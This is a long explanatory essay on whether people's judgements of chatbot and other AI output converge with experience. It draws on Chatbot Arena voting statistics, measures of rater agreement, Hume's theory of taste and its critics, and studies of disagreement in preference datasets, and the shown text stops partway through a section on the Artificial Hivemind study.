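# Whether human judgements of AI output quality converge over time

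## What it would mean for judgements of AI output to converge

In human evaluation of AI output, people judge what an AI system has produced, such as a chatbot's answer, a generated image or a proposal for a research project. AI companies use these judgements to train models and compare them with one another. The public mostly sees the judgements in leaderboards, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers. Raters (the people who judge, whether paid annotators, experts or members of the public) often disagree about which of two outputs is better. If that disagreement shrinks as raters gain experience, the judgement of experienced raters comes close to a measurement of quality; otherwise, it is more like an opinion poll, with a result that depends on who is asked.

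### Scores, choices and votes

The simplest way to collect a verdict is to show a rater one output and ask for a score. OpenAI had 15 trained raters score summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. A score is an absolute judgement, in which the rater judges one output, or a set, against a standard held in mind. Nobody else can inspect that standard, and some raters are harsh with everything they read. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) used the OpenAI scores to estimate how severe each rater was and how far each one avoided the ends of the scale. The model T5 had the best raw average, but two models trained on human feedback overtook it once the scores were corrected for these habits.

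Asking raters to pick the better of two outputs avoids some of this trouble, because a harsh rater and a generous one can pick the same winner every time even if they would never give the same score. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give a similar reason in *Chatbot Arena* for building their public voting site around pairs. They could not expect so many users to apply the same grading scheme.

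Chatbot Arena is the best-known source of public votes on AI. Researchers opened the site in spring 2023 under LMSYS, a collaboration among several universities (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025), and a company named Arena now owns it. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models side by side, and votes that the left is better, the right is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that announced the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) used about 4,700 votes from its first week. Arena put the total above 82 million in June 2026.

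The "both are bad" button records an absolute judgement in a vote that is otherwise relative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the difference with a small model. The voter perceives some quality in each answer and has a threshold, which is the lowest quality they will accept. If even the better answer falls below the threshold, the voter rejects both; otherwise they pick the better one. People can therefore become harder to please without changing their minds about which answer is better. Suppose a voter sees a quality of 5 in answer A and 7 in answer B. With a threshold of 6, they vote for B. If their threshold rises to 8, they press "both are bad", even though their opinion of each answer is the same.

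Companies pay for annotation mostly to fine-tune models, check quality, and collect preference data, which are records of human choices between outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train several of the models in the OpenAI summary study, developers collect choices between pairs of outputs, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the reward model. The reward model gives each output a single score, however much the raters disagreed about it.

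Human labels also serve to check automated judges, which are language models that stand in for human raters. Usually, several people rate each item, their ratings are combined into one "gold label", and the automated judge is scored on how often it matches that label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items have more than one defensible rating, and so no single right label. Public voting is also not fully separate from training, since Arena shares some of its voters' feedback with model developers, according to its *How It Works*.

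### How much two raters agree

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Chiang and colleagues used it to compare their voters with experts, graduate students who rejudged a sample of past battles. The students did not know which models had written the answers and could check facts with a search engine. The voters agreed with an expert on 72.8% to 83.1% of battles. The two experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of battles when GPT-4-Turbo faced the much weaker Llama-2-13B, but on only 79.4% when it faced GPT-3.5-Turbo. So agreement depends on the pair of models as well as on the raters. If a site's match-ups became more lopsided, agreement would rise even if nobody's taste had changed.

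An agreement rate also flatters people who guess. Two raters who each toss a fair coin between left and right will agree half the time. Kappa is the agreement rate corrected for this, and *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives its general form:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs when chance alone would give 50, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The same 73 matches would be expected if the raters agreed on 46 pairs and tossed coins for the other 54, matching on 27 of those by chance. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, acknowledges that the bands are arbitrary.

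The chance agreement of 50 in that example holds only if the raters pick left and right about equally often. When both favour the same side, they agree by chance more often. In an extreme case from another medical study, *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but kappa was only 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same.

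The Chatbot Arena check may have a similar problem. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles by the crowd's votes and in 89.4% by the first expert's. Two raters who favoured GPT-4-Turbo at those rates without reading the answers would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.746). The crowd and that expert agreed on 72.8% of battles. The 75% estimate is rough because it ignores ties, and it doesn't show that the voters were guessing. But it does make the 72.8% weak evidence that the crowd and the expert agreed about particular answers, and not only that GPT-4-Turbo was the better model.

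Scores have the same problem. On the OpenAI summaries, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that pairs of raters gave the same mark for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.50. For coherence, it was 0.31. They attributed the low values to a heavy skew in the marks, with most raters giving many 7s.

### What a leaderboard rating contains

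Leaderboards don't report agreement. They pool the votes into Bradley–Terry ratings, which are strength scores for each model, inferred from its wins and losses in paired comparisons. The method looks for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. On the chess-style scale that Chatbot Arena adopted, if model A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, then

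$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. The stronger model is expected to win about 64% of the time with a 100-point lead, 76% with 200 points, and 91% with 400. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update to the site's method, lists GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and the older GPT-4-0613 at 1153. That 64-point gap gives an expected win rate of 59%, counting a tie as half a win. A model can therefore have a visible lead on a leaderboard even when voters disagree a great deal, since the weaker model still gets about four votes in ten.

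The rating can't distinguish between two kinds of disagreement that would produce the same 64-point gap. All voters might share one taste, with the older model doing better on about four prompts in ten. Or 59% of voters might always prefer the newer model, while the rest always prefer the older one.

The ratings also cannot show whether voters have become harder to please, because the formula uses only the gap between two ratings. Adding 100 points to every model changes no prediction. The "both are bad" button is the only one that bears on the question, but it has no natural place in a system of wins and losses, and designers have handled it differently. Someone in a Hugging Face discussion of the leaderboard, *Human level representation?*, quoted rating code that scores such a vote as an ordinary tie. In a comparison tool from NVIDIA, the same vote lowers both models' ratings.

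### Convergence and drift

To say anything about change, one has to ask again. Imagine two raters who score the same answer out of ten on three dates.

| Start | Six months later | A year later | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | not asked | not asked | Agreement at one moment |
| 4 and 8 | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 | Convergence |
| 4 and 8 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 | Drift |
| 4 and 8 | 5 and 6 | 4 and 8 | Agreement that did not last |

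Convergence is a lasting fall in the disagreement between raters about the same fixed items. If two raters first score an item 4 and 8 and later score it 5 and 6, their scores have converged, because the gap has shrunk from four points to one. Drift is a change over time in the verdicts raters give to the same fixed items, whether or not they come to agree more. If the later scores are 2 and 6 instead, they have only drifted, because both raters are two points harsher but still four points apart. Convergence and drift can happen together, as when 4 and 8 become 2 and 3.

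Most published figures on agreement belong in the top row of the table. A kappa of 0.46 measured on a single date doesn't show whether agreement was lower or higher in the past.

The word "fixed" matters in both definitions. If the models improve between the two dates, raters may give the same scores only because their standards rose too. Chen and colleagues therefore studied only models whose versions do not change, and found that voters rejected both answers more and more often while their preferences between the models mostly held steady. The mix of voters matters just as much. If enthusiasts leave a site and sceptics arrive, its average verdict will fall even if no individual has become harsher.

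Drift in raters' standards can also distort measures of agreement. If two raters sort 100 outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, each accepts half, and they agree on 90, kappa is 0.80. Suppose that a year later both have grown much stricter and accept only 10 outputs each, but they still agree on 90. Kappa falls to 0.44 because the agreement expected by chance has risen from 50 outputs to 82. Someone who looked only at kappa would think the raters had grown apart, while the agreement rate alone would show no change at all.

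### Where the three views part

The first view is an old one about taste, best known from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. It holds that disagreement narrows with practice, comparison and time until a lasting core of shared judgement remains. The second holds that disagreement persists because people want different things from the same output, and go on wanting them however carefully they look. The third holds that everyone's standards keep changing, so people will judge the same output differently next year. This could be true alongside either of the other views, since changing standards may or may not bring raters closer together. The sharpest conflict is between the first two views.

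Much of that conflict depends on how much disagreement is error. More care will close the gap if one rater missed a false statement that the other caught, but not if one likes long answers and the other likes short ones. Chiang and colleagues thought that both kinds of disagreement occurred on their site. They attributed the 10% to 20% disagreement between experts mostly to prompts that have no single right answer, and the further 5 to 10 points between crowd and experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This was their interpretation of the votes, which they did not test with a separate measurement. To separate error from preference more reliably, the same person has to judge the same item twice, since people should often correct a slip on a second look but repeat a stable preference. Even then, some disagreement is neither error nor taste, as Guerdan and colleagues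 point out. Two raters may both think that "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers to whether a comment is toxic, but tick different boxes if the form allows only one.

The views also differ over the effect of experience. Those who expect narrowing predict that raters will disagree less about a fixed set of items as they gain practice, and that agreement will keep improving after they stop making careless mistakes. Those who expect persistence can accept the early improvement, but predict that it will level off well short of agreement. On the third view, experience mainly raises people's standards, so those who have used better models become stricter with older ones.

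Raters may also come to agree after discussing an answer or seeing one another's scores. Two raters who gave it 4 and 8 may move to 5 and 6 because one pointed out a real flaw that the other can now see, or because one gave way. Supporters of the first view would call the result discovery and its critics would call it influence, but the initial scores can't show which it was. Asking each rater again, alone and some months later, helps distinguish the two, although a borrowed opinion can also last. Blind voting, as on Chatbot Arena, keeps a model's reputation out of the individual vote, but it can't undo what voters have already absorbed from other people about what a good answer looks like.

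## The case that judgements converge on a shared core

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), gave the best-known argument that experienced judges will come to agree. He started from the problem that people's feelings about the same thing differ, and a feeling can't be false. His examples are mostly poems and speeches, but anyone who collects ratings faces the same problem.

### Hume's argument, step by step

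Hume thought that taste varies even more than it seems to. Everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation, because the words themselves imply praise or blame. Critics disagree only when they have to say whether a particular page is elegant. Raters of AI output can likewise agree only on the words. They may all accept a guideline that answers should be clear and helpful, but disagree about which of two answers is clearer.

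Hume agreed with sceptics that beauty exists only in the mind, but he denied that every taste is therefore as good as any other. The sceptics rejected any standard of taste because a feeling of pleasure isn't a claim about anything outside the person who has it. The facts can't make it wrong, as they can the belief that Paris is in Spain. Hume summarised their conclusion as "a thousand different sentiments, excited by the same object, are all right". He thought it as absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with Milton as to think a molehill as high as Tenerife. He noticed that people treat tastes as equal only when the two works are close in merit.

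He then turned to works that last. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in the Paris and London of Hume's day. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a while, but his faults show once later generations or foreigners read him. Local fashion can't explain why people with different religions, governments and languages go on admiring the same poem for two thousand years. Hume concluded that human minds share a structure that makes certain qualities tend to please them.

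Many people don't respond to Homer. Hume compared them to a man with a fever, who wouldn't trust his own palate. We call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's real colour, even if colour depends on the eye, and Hume thought of beauty in the same way. Much of his argument depends on this comparison, because if beauty is like colour, a disagreement about a great work is evidence that at least one of the judges lacks something.

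He named five marks of a good judge. The last column below gives a modern case for each.

| Mark | What happens without it | A possible case with AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | The judge notices only the obvious qualities | A rater misses one false date in a fluent answer |
| Practice | The judge's impressions are confused and hesitant | A newcomer likes an answer but can't tell which parts are good |
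| Comparison | The judge admires trifles, having seen nothing better | Someone marvels at the first AI image they see |
| Freedom from prejudice | Friendship, rivalry or local custom decides the verdict | A rater favours the company whose products they own |
| Good sense | The judge can't follow the reasoning or see whether the work fits its purpose | A rater scores a proof that they don't understand |

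Few people have all five, and Hume made the "joint verdict" of those who do the standard of taste.

To explain delicacy, he borrowed a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask that everyone expects to be excellent. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at them. When someone empties the cask, they find an old key with a leather thong tied to it at the bottom, so the two men, who had seemed to contradict each other, were each partly right.

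The key proves that there was iron in the wine, but not that iron makes wine worse. For that, Hume relied on general rules of art, drawn from works that people have admired for a long time. A good critic can start from a rule that an opponent already accepts, illustrate it with examples where the opponent feels its force, and then show that it also covers the passage in dispute. The opponent should then admit to having missed something. In AI output, a bug in a program or an invented quotation is like the key. It is there whether or not a rater notices it, and nearly everyone agrees that it is a fault. A dispute over the tone of a condolence letter has no such evidence, so only the general rules could settle it.

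### Where Hume expected disagreement to last

Hume made two exceptions, for differences in temperament and in the manners of an age or country, where he thought neither side was at fault. A reader may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and nobody could argue them out of it. Readers also differ in whether they prefer concise or copious writing, and whether they care most about correctness or will forgive twenty faults for one brilliant stroke. As for manners, comedy is harder to enjoy in another age or country, for example, because audiences like seeing customs like their own. Hume thought readers should make allowances for unfamiliar customs, such as princesses fetching their own water, but he counted it as a real flaw in a poem if the poet depicted cruelty without condemning it.

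These exceptions cover much of what people dispute about chatbots. Users differ over whether they want three sentences or three pages, and over whether they want every claim hedged or would rather have a bold idea with some mistakes in it. Hume called this kind of difference innocent, so his view doesn't imply that even excellent judges will ever agree completely.

Scholars disagree about who Hume's true judges are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some take them to be ideal figures who never differ, while others take them to be real people with tastes they can't escape. Only the second reading can be tested on raters, because under the first, any disagreement between actual experts shows that they weren't ideal enough.

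### Paul Graham's modern version

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham reached a similar conclusion in *How Art Can Be Good* (2006), though he gave critics less authority. He starts from the premise that the purpose of art is to interest an audience, so good art is art that does this well. Members of an audience have a lot in common: nearly all humans find faces engaging, for instance, and respond to strong colours and to pictures of solid objects. In his view, some works appeal to a circle of friends, others to a generation or a culture, and a few to almost anyone. Graham thinks that when people call a work good without saying for whom, they mean good for humans in general.

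*Is There Such a Thing as Good Taste?* (Graham, 2021) also compares art with vaccines. Immunity arises inside each person's body, and a vaccine that protects one person may fail in another, yet nobody concludes that calling a vaccine "effective" is meaningless. On this account, objectivity comes in degrees and depends on how similarly people react. The essay also argues by reductio. If no taste is better than any other, then no art is better than any other, and nobody can say that Leonardo painted better than a randomly chosen eight-year-old.

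Graham thinks a vote on which art is best would mostly measure error. One source of error is fame. He suspects that if the *Mona Lisa* hung under an unknown painter's name, most visitors who had never seen it would walk past. Artists also use tricks, and some illustrators make a careful drawing look like a quick sketch so that viewers will overrate their skill. People also talk themselves into liking what they think they should like. All these errors can wear off. Graham advises going back to a famous painting for several days, until the effect of its fame fades, and learning how the tricks work, since a trick that people recognise usually stops working on them. Errors that come from one's own time and place are harder to remove, but he thinks wide travel and knowledge of the past help.

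Judgements should converge if the errors that differ from person to person wear off while the shared human response stays. Blind voting on AI answers removes one of the errors Graham describes, the influence of brand, but it doesn't remove the influence of tricks. For example, an answer that sounds confident can still win votes from people who don't check it.

But Graham's examples don't establish as much as he needs. A mediocre portrait also has a face in it, so a shared interest in faces gives no reason to rank one portrait above another. His clearest comparisons, such as the Sistine Chapel ceiling against a blank canvas, are as lopsided as Milton against Ogilby. Someone who expects disagreement to persist can accept all of them. They can also accept that Leonardo had more skill than a child, while holding that people differ in how much they value what he was skilled at. Graham partly agrees.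 He thinks that works of art have only a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite winner and others have none, and that even knowledgeable viewers with clear minds would still disagree to some extent. He doesn't say how many pairs have a winner, which is what someone comparing two strong AI models needs to know.

### The charge of circularity

Hume's critics have long accused him of arguing in a circle. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, good works are the ones that good critics approve, good critics are people with the five marks, and people have the five marks if they approve good works. Good critics would then agree on good works by definition. A company makes the same mistake with AI ratings if it keeps only the raters who match its gold labels and then reports that its best raters agree on quality, because it selected them for agreeing.

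Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume can use the test of time to identify good works before he identifies any judges. Critics can draw rules about what pleases and what doesn't from the works that pass this test. Those rules help to identify people with delicate taste, who can then judge new works that no rule fully covers. Windsor imagines two visitors in front of Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's receding hand is too large, and the other, who had missed it, agrees that it is a fault. If this keeps happening, the second visitor has reason to think that the first has more delicate taste. Praising the painting would be little evidence of this, because nearly everyone praises it.

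Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, likens Hume's critics to judges in common-law traditions, and Windsor reports that she also takes critics' verdicts to form much of the rules of art. Windsor objects that critics can't create the rules if we first need the rules to identify the critics.

The test of time can break the circle only if it is reliable, and its record is mixed. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. The American painter Thomas Kinkade won a large public against the consensus of critics. Windsor suggests that the test may give the right result in both cases after another two centuries, which is possible but leaves them unsettled until then. Hume himself thought it as absurd to put John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison as to put Ogilby level with Milton, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has probably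 outlasted anything Addison wrote. Works can also fade because readers lose the background they need. The reviewer of a book of essays on Hume, *Reading David Hume’s “Of the Standard of Taste”*, admits to not having known the ancient satirist Lucian, whom one of the contributors discusses.

A more serious worry is that lasting admiration may spread by imitation. Art historians often credit the revival of Caravaggio's reputation to one critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter whose admiration comes first so long as it becomes general and lasts. But Hume says that each convert to a great poet brings about new conversions, which would also happen if people were copying one another. The history of a single work doesn't show whether admiration spread through merit or imitation, though experiments on popularity can separate the two. Admiration from foreign readers is better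 evidence of merit than admiration from later readers in the same country, provided the foreign readers didn't learn what to admire from the same teachers.

Windsor also finds a weakness that his reply doesn't remove. Hume assumed that everyone would accept his five marks of a good critic, but the art critic Clement Greenberg was known for giving a verdict without studying a painting first, and some dance music may be best appreciated while drunk. Windsor responds by allowing several "worlds" of taste, each with its own standard and good judges. This is more plausible than a single human standard, but it concedes much of the case for convergence. Judges would converge within each world but could still disagree across worlds, which is close to what people who expect lasting disagreement believe.

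### Why follow the good judges?

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why anyone else should care what good judges like, even if such judges exist and agree. A person who enjoys Kinkade's paintings of cottages already gets pleasure from them, and that better-trained people enjoy something else seems to be a fact about those people.

Levinson answers that the judges are useful guides. Works that have pleased people across many ages probably have an unusual power to reward attention, so someone who can fully appreciate them is likely to be good at finding other works with the same power. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, an essay that builds on Levinson, treats the standard as a way for people to predict which works will please them most.

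This is a good answer, but it makes the authority of experts depend on an empirical claim that could be false. An expert's verdict on two chatbot answers matters to an ordinary user if, with more experience, the user would come to share it and be glad of the change. If the user would always prefer the other answer, the verdict is no guide to what they will come to prefer. More experience may also have a drawback. Hume admitted that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner, although he thought a delicate taste for beauty was always worth having. A rater who has learned to dislike stock phrases might enjoy most AI writing less than before.

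The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste marks class. People learn from their families and schools what to admire, and a liking for difficult art sets apart those with an advantaged upbringing. On that account, cultivated judges agree because they had the same kind of education. Hume's own wording fits this objection, since his example of someone whom the crudest painting would impress is "a peasant or Indian".

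Katai, in a 2024 thesis that examines Hume's critics through Bourdieu, replies that criticism involves more than elitism and social power. Following the philosopher Alexander Nehamas, Katai suggests that critics can offer a variety of interpretations without setting any standard. This defends critics but gives up the claim that their judgements converge. A defender of Hume would do better to appeal to the judgements of foreigners and later generations, because a taste that signals rank in one society should carry no status in another. But as Windsor notes, Hume's own list of masterpieces is narrowly Western and classical, so he never tested his claim this way. The same doubt applies to a panel of expert raters who all went to similar universities.

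Scott Alexander goes further and doubts that trained taste refers to anything beyond itself. In *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he points out that sophisticated people admired ornate Beaux-Arts buildings in 1930 and would have laughed at anyone who built one in 1950. He argues that fashions change that fast but shared human responses don't. He finds it most helpful to think of taste as a priesthood with half-invented reasons for its rules, whose members scoff at trainees until they feel real discomfort when someone breaks a rule. If he is right, even strong and sincere agreement among experts may only show that they had the same training.

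Hume and Graham can both answer the example of the buildings, because neither rests his case on what experts think in any one decade. Hume expected bad work to be popular for a time, and Graham says that the paintings experts admire in one generation are often very different from those that experts admired a few generations earlier. But if people call a verdict a fashion whenever it is reversed, and part of the core whenever it lasts, nothing could count against the view. To avoid this, they have to say beforehand which verdicts should last.

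The blogger Ozy disputes Alexander's starting point, that experts and ordinary people like opposite things. In *Critically acclaimed art is also popular*, on the blog Thing of Things, Ozy points out that a critics' poll of the greatest films ranks a three-and-a-half-hour study of a housewife first but also includes *The Godfather* and *Singin' in the Rain*. In Ozy's view, critics like most of what the public likes, plus some strange things, which would fit a shared core well. The evidence is thin, though, because Ozy chose the examples and many people already know such films are classics when they watch them.

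Alexander has since suggested a better kind of evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste* (2026), he imagines a blindfolded food critic who doesn't know which restaurant cooked the meal and unknowingly gets the same dish several times. If the critic's scores for a repeated dish match no better than scores for two different dishes, nobody should listen to the critic. This test adds a consistency check to Hume's requirement that a judge be unprejudiced. The game designer Frank Lantz, whom Alexander quotes, objects that art gets its meaning from its context, so a blind test removes part of what people are judging. The objection has less force for a chatbot's explanation of a tax form than for a painting. Chatbot Arena already hides the models' names, but its voters mostly judge new answers to their own prompts, so ordinary voting doesn't test whether they would judge the same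 answers consistently.

### What the view predicts for AI output

The main prediction is that practice and comparison will bring raters closer together on a fixed set of outputs. Hume and Graham would expect agreement to rise first on pairs with a clear gap in quality, and to rise least where two outputs are nearly equal or differ mainly in length or style. Part of the gain should come from raters noticing more flaws. When a practised rater points out a flaw that a new rater missed, the new rater should usually accept it, and still consider it a flaw when judging the answer alone months later.

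Hume's remarks on comparison lead to a different prediction about scores. He wrote that inferior work gives pain to a person who knows the best of its kind. Raters who have used better models should therefore give an old answer a lower score than they once did. But their choice between two old answers should mostly stay the same, since they would now rate both lower. The voting pattern that Chen and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena fits this prediction, but it isn't evidence for one view over the other, because people who think that standards keep moving also expect voters to become stricter.

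Some outputs should fall further than others. Hume described a "florid and superficial" beauty that pleases at first and soon palls. In Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, Alexander similarly complains that AI prose overuses easy techniques that work well in moderation, until readers are sick of them. Readers may have discovered that the technique was always shallow, which would support Hume, or they may just be tired of it and would have gone on liking it had it stayed rare. One could test this by having people who have read very little AI writing reread an early chatbot story several times. If they also come to like it less, the fault is probably in the story.

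The hardest prediction to test is that agreement will outlast changes of fashion. The oldest votes on Chatbot Arena date from spring 2023, so even the oldest chatbot answers there are less than four years old. Most answers also have one reader, who uses them once, whereas Homer lasted because people kept choosing to copy and read him. People won't keep returning to old chatbot replies in this way unless researchers arrange it. Researchers would have to save a set of outputs now, record how today's raters judge them, and have new raters judge them in later years without knowing which model wrote each one or when. The outputs would need to have a lasting purpose, as stories, images and explanations of a theorem do. A good answer about this year's tax rules will be a bad one in ten years even if tastes stay the same.

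Hume's other test, whether foreigners agree, takes less time. Suppose raters in Brazil and Japan judge the same 100 pairs of AI images, and over two years agreement between raters in the same country rises from 65% to 80%. If agreement between Brazilian and Japanese raters also rises to 80%, that is good evidence for a shared core, provided the two groups haven't been learning from the same websites. If it stays at 65%, each country has converged on its own taste. If both countries reach 80% but reverse many of their choices when the next style of image becomes popular, Alexander's fashion explanation would fit better than Hume's.

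## The case that disagreement persists

Hume treated blameless differences of temperament as exceptions to a shared standard of taste. People who expect disagreement about AI output to persist think such differences are the normal case, because most requests to a chatbot have several good answers. In their view, disagreement among raters contains information about both the answers and the raters, and averaging the ratings destroys it.

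### From noise to information

Annotation projects that keep only the majority's label for each item treat minority opinions as mistakes. Some projects also drop the items that divide people most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences* that the original release of HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers with human scores, left out the samples with high disagreement.

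Aroyo and Welty argued against this practice in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) cites the article for the point that attentive people may disagree, without anyone making an error, because a text or task is ambiguous. Other researchers studied the raters and found that judgements of offensive language, for instance, vary with a rater's background and identity. A majority label of "offensive" then depends partly on who was in the majority. Proponents of the perspectives view of annotation therefore argue that a dataset should keep every rater's label as a record of how that person sees the item.

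Pluralistic alignment applies this idea to the behaviour of AI systems. It aims to build systems that serve people with different values and preferences, and recent papers often cite Sorensen and colleagues (2024) for this aim. A chatbot could adapt to each user, or it could give what researchers call an Overton response, which sets out several reasonable readings of a request instead of picking one. Either way, developers need to know where people disagree, and they can't learn that from one majority label per item.

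Assuming every item has one right label can also mislead people who choose automated judges. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether comments were toxic. Using the usual method, they picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for items with several reasonable ratings.

### Why more careful rating may not settle it

The argument starts with how little information a request usually contains. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. The question doesn't indicate whether the asker wants to think the choice through or is in the shop and needs a quick answer. Two raters can read both answers carefully, agree about everything in them,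 and still prefer different ones because they imagined different askers.

Even when a request is clear, people may want different things from the answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would like the reply to draw on their faith, while others would prefer a secular reply about healing taking time. Neither group has overlooked anything, so rereading the replies would give them no reason to change their preference.

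If unsaid details cause disagreement, spelling them out should reduce it. In a study by Nakamura and colleagues, three researchers separately sorted 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies by written rules. Crowd workers and 13 language models sorted texts by the same rules. The texts that divided the researchers also tended to divide the crowd workers and the models, which suggests that the texts or the rules were ambiguous. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose.

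Better instructions removed some of the disagreement, which counts partly against the view that it persists. But instructions can only raise agreement so far without changing the question. Nakamura and colleagues point out that anyone can replicate a rule that counts keywords, but that such a rule usually no longer measures the concept the researchers cared about. Raters told always to choose the shorter of two answers would also agree almost perfectly, but they would be judging length rather than quality.

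The result also suggests that some preference datasets exaggerate lasting disagreement. Their raters often judge requests that somebody else wrote, so they have to guess what that person wanted. If they disagree about whether an explanation is too technical, they may be disagreeing about how much physics a stranger knows, and asking the stranger would settle it. In the bereaved user's case, however, raters may still disagree about whether a chatbot should talk about faith even if they all know that the user is religious.

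### What raters split over

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied how often and why raters disagreed in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They restored the samples missing from the original HelpSteer2 release, which gave them about 12,000 pairs.

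Raters split on 39% of the answer pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A pair counted as split if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had a rater who thought it significantly better than the other.

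To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers drew up ten categories from 100 split pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 split pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe the database or act like it? | 20% | 22% |
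| Length | 356 words or 53 on the necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
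| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A false claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and errors in the answers contributed to at most a quarter of cases. The researchers conclude that raters disagree mostly because their preferences differ, not because they make mistakes.

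The table doesn't quite establish that. Its last row covers the chatbot's mistakes, and no row covers raters who stopped reading or clicked the wrong button. Such slips can't be seen in the text, but anyone who looks for a cause afterwards will probably find one, because two answers to the same request nearly always differ in length or layout. The shares would be more informative beside the same count for pairs on which all the raters agreed. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa 0.59 and 0.58), and with samples this small, a share of 38% could easily be ten points off. The refusal shares also depend on the choice of prompts. MultiPref includes requests from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, which may be why refusals divided its raters so much more often.

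Another part of the study gives better evidence against carelessness. The researchers trained models to predict the spread of ratings an answer would receive, then used them to identify pairs of answers where some raters significantly preferred one and some the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of these models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models, which give each answer a single score, did slightly worse than guessing. If raters split only because of random slips, the text of the answers would not have helped the models find these pairs. Still, 0.65 isn't far above guessing, and a confusing answer may cause more slips.

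### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

Four raters can't show much about how a larger group is divided. Even if 80% of people prefer answer A, four raters will split two against two about 15% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by collecting 25 ratings per item. It used 50 queries from Infinity-Chat, the paper's collection of about 26,000 real user queries that have no single right answer. For each of the 50 queries, 25 people scored each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the answers in each of ten pairs. In total, 2,296 annotators gave 31,250 ratings.

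Raters often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. On some pairs, their choices were spread almost evenly across all the options, which ranged from one answer being much better, through "similar", to the other being much better. They disagreed despite having a good deal in common. All had English as their first language, and about 85% of those who gave their details were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

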